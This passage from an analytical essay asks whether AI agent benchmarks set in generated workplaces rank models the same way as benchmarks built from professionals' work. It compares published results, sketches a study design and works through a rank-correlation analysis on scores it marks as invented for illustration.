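Much of the spread in these percentages comes from different definitions of success. A score of 0.70 in a generated workplace can be compared with one of them only if both are based on the same definition.

Even these tests leave out part of office work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to come with greater usefulness in real work, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that a model could do a whole job.

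### Whether the published rankings agree

Published results include only a few direct comparisons between an invented workplace and tests built from professionals' work. AutoBuddy-Bench, the workplace Chen and colleagues generated, has at least two models in common with each of three such tests.

| Pair of models | AutoBuddy-Bench | Test built from professionals' work | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
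| Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.698, 0.488 | GDPval-AA: 1866, 1600 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | 0.698, 0.680 | APEX-Agents, banking tasks: 73.7%, 70.8% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 0.523, 0.631 | Remote Labor Index: 8.3%, 6.3% | No |

The banking scores come from Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. Two matches out of three are no evidence of agreement, because coin tosses would produce at least two matches half the time. The one mismatch is not strong evidence against agreement either, because the percentages correspond to 20 and 15 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Many of those projects also involve design or video, which AutoBuddy-Bench doesn't cover, and the testers ran the models with different software and settings.

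Even within one generated workplace, models can rank differently on finding tasks and carrying them out. Across the 17 models on AutoBuddy-Bench, the correlation between the precision of a model's task list and the quality of its work on the tasks it found was 0.27. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.66. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came 13th for finding tasks and third for carrying them out. Tests such as GDPval give the model its task, so the fair comparison is with the score for carrying out tasks, not the overall score.

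Generated workplaces don't always agree with each other either. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Grok 4.7 on AutoBuddy-Bench but did worse than Grok in OfficeTown.

Epoch's November results show how much a close match on benchmarks can hide. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch's own tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and no model met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

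There were few tasks, so the reliability of the 17-point gap depends on how much it varied from task to task. If its standard deviation was 25 points, 11 tasks (the number in October) would give a standard error of 7.5 points, and the gap would probably be real. If it was 40 points, the standard error would be 12, and the gap could be luck.

The index is also not a generated workplace, so its failure to predict Epoch's results doesn't show that generated workplaces would fail too. The index averages over fields in which models have different strengths. Lee's earlier breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. A generated workplace that closely matched the job might predict better than a broad average.

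Models also rank differently on different kinds of real work. GDPx is a benchmark of 206 tasks from 14 specialist data suppliers, covering fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2. Scores from a generated law firm could therefore predict how models rank in real law firms but be a poor guide to how they rank in research groups like Epoch.

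### Designing a study of agreement

A direct study would need a firm whose employees consent to take part, and it would leave out messages from outsiders who haven't consented. The researchers would choose about 60 tasks that employees had already finished. For each task, they would restore a copy of the mailboxes, files and records from the morning it arose. The assistants would work on this copy, so they couldn't send a real customer an invoice by mistake.

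For each real task, the researchers would then create a counterpart in a generated workplace. The generator model would get a description of the firm's industry and size, the employee's role, the amount of mail, the number of documents needed and the kind of action required, but none of the firm's text. A third version could keep the real task and its evidence but surround them with irrelevant generated mail. If the models' ranking changed between the real workplace and this version, the added mail would be the likely cause.

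Every model would have the same tools, instructions and number of attempts in each workplace. People who do the job would grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and the researchers would mix in the employees' original work for comparison. The graders would probably recognise their own firm and so know which workplace was real. The researchers should therefore fix the marking criteria for both workplaces before any model runs.

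Testing eight models on 60 tasks in each of two workplaces would produce 960 results to grade. If two graders each spent 20 minutes on every result, grading would take 640 hours, about a fifth of the time spent writing the tasks for TheAgentCompany.

The scores below are invented to show the analysis.

| Model | Generated workplace | Rank | Real workplace | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 1 | 0.41 | 3 |
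| B | 0.68 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 |
| C | 0.65 | 3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| D | 0.59 | 4 | 0.37 | 4 |
| E | 0.54 | 5 | 0.28 | 6 |
| F | 0.47 | 6 | 0.33 | 5 |
| G | 0.38 | 7 | 0.20 | 7 |
| H | 0.29 | 8 | 0.16 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/504 ≈ 0.88.

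A common approximation for the 95% interval converts ρ to z = artanh(ρ), adds and subtracts 1.96 × √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)), and converts the results back. For eight models, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The same correlation would give an interval of 0.64 to 0.96 with 17 models and 0.73 to 0.95 with 30. Adding models would therefore narrow the interval a great deal, but each one adds grading work.

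A high correlation can also hide disagreement about the best models. A firm that picked the top model in the generated workplace would get model A, which is only third in the real one. Among the top four models, the correlation is 0.2. Weak models are easy to rank, so including several raises the overall correlation. When Chen and colleagues left out the three models that were worst at finding tasks, their correlation of 0.27 fell to −0.30.

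Noise in the scores makes agreement between the generated and real workplaces look worse than it is. To measure the noise, the researchers could give every model two comparable sets of tasks in each workplace and correlate the scores from the two sets. If that correlation were 0.9 in the generated workplace and 0.7 in the real one, even perfect underlying agreement would produce a correlation of only about √(0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79 between the workplaces, so an observed 0.75 would be an excellent result.

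Predicting how high a model will score in the real workplace takes a separate calculation. The invented models average 0.54 in the generated workplace and 0.34 in the real one, but the gap ranges from 0.13 for models C and H to 0.31 for model A. Subtracting the average gap of 0.20 from a new model's generated-workplace score would therefore give only a rough prediction. If the gap varies randomly around that average, a ninth model that scored 0.60 in the generated workplace would probably score between about 0.23 and 0.57 in the real one.
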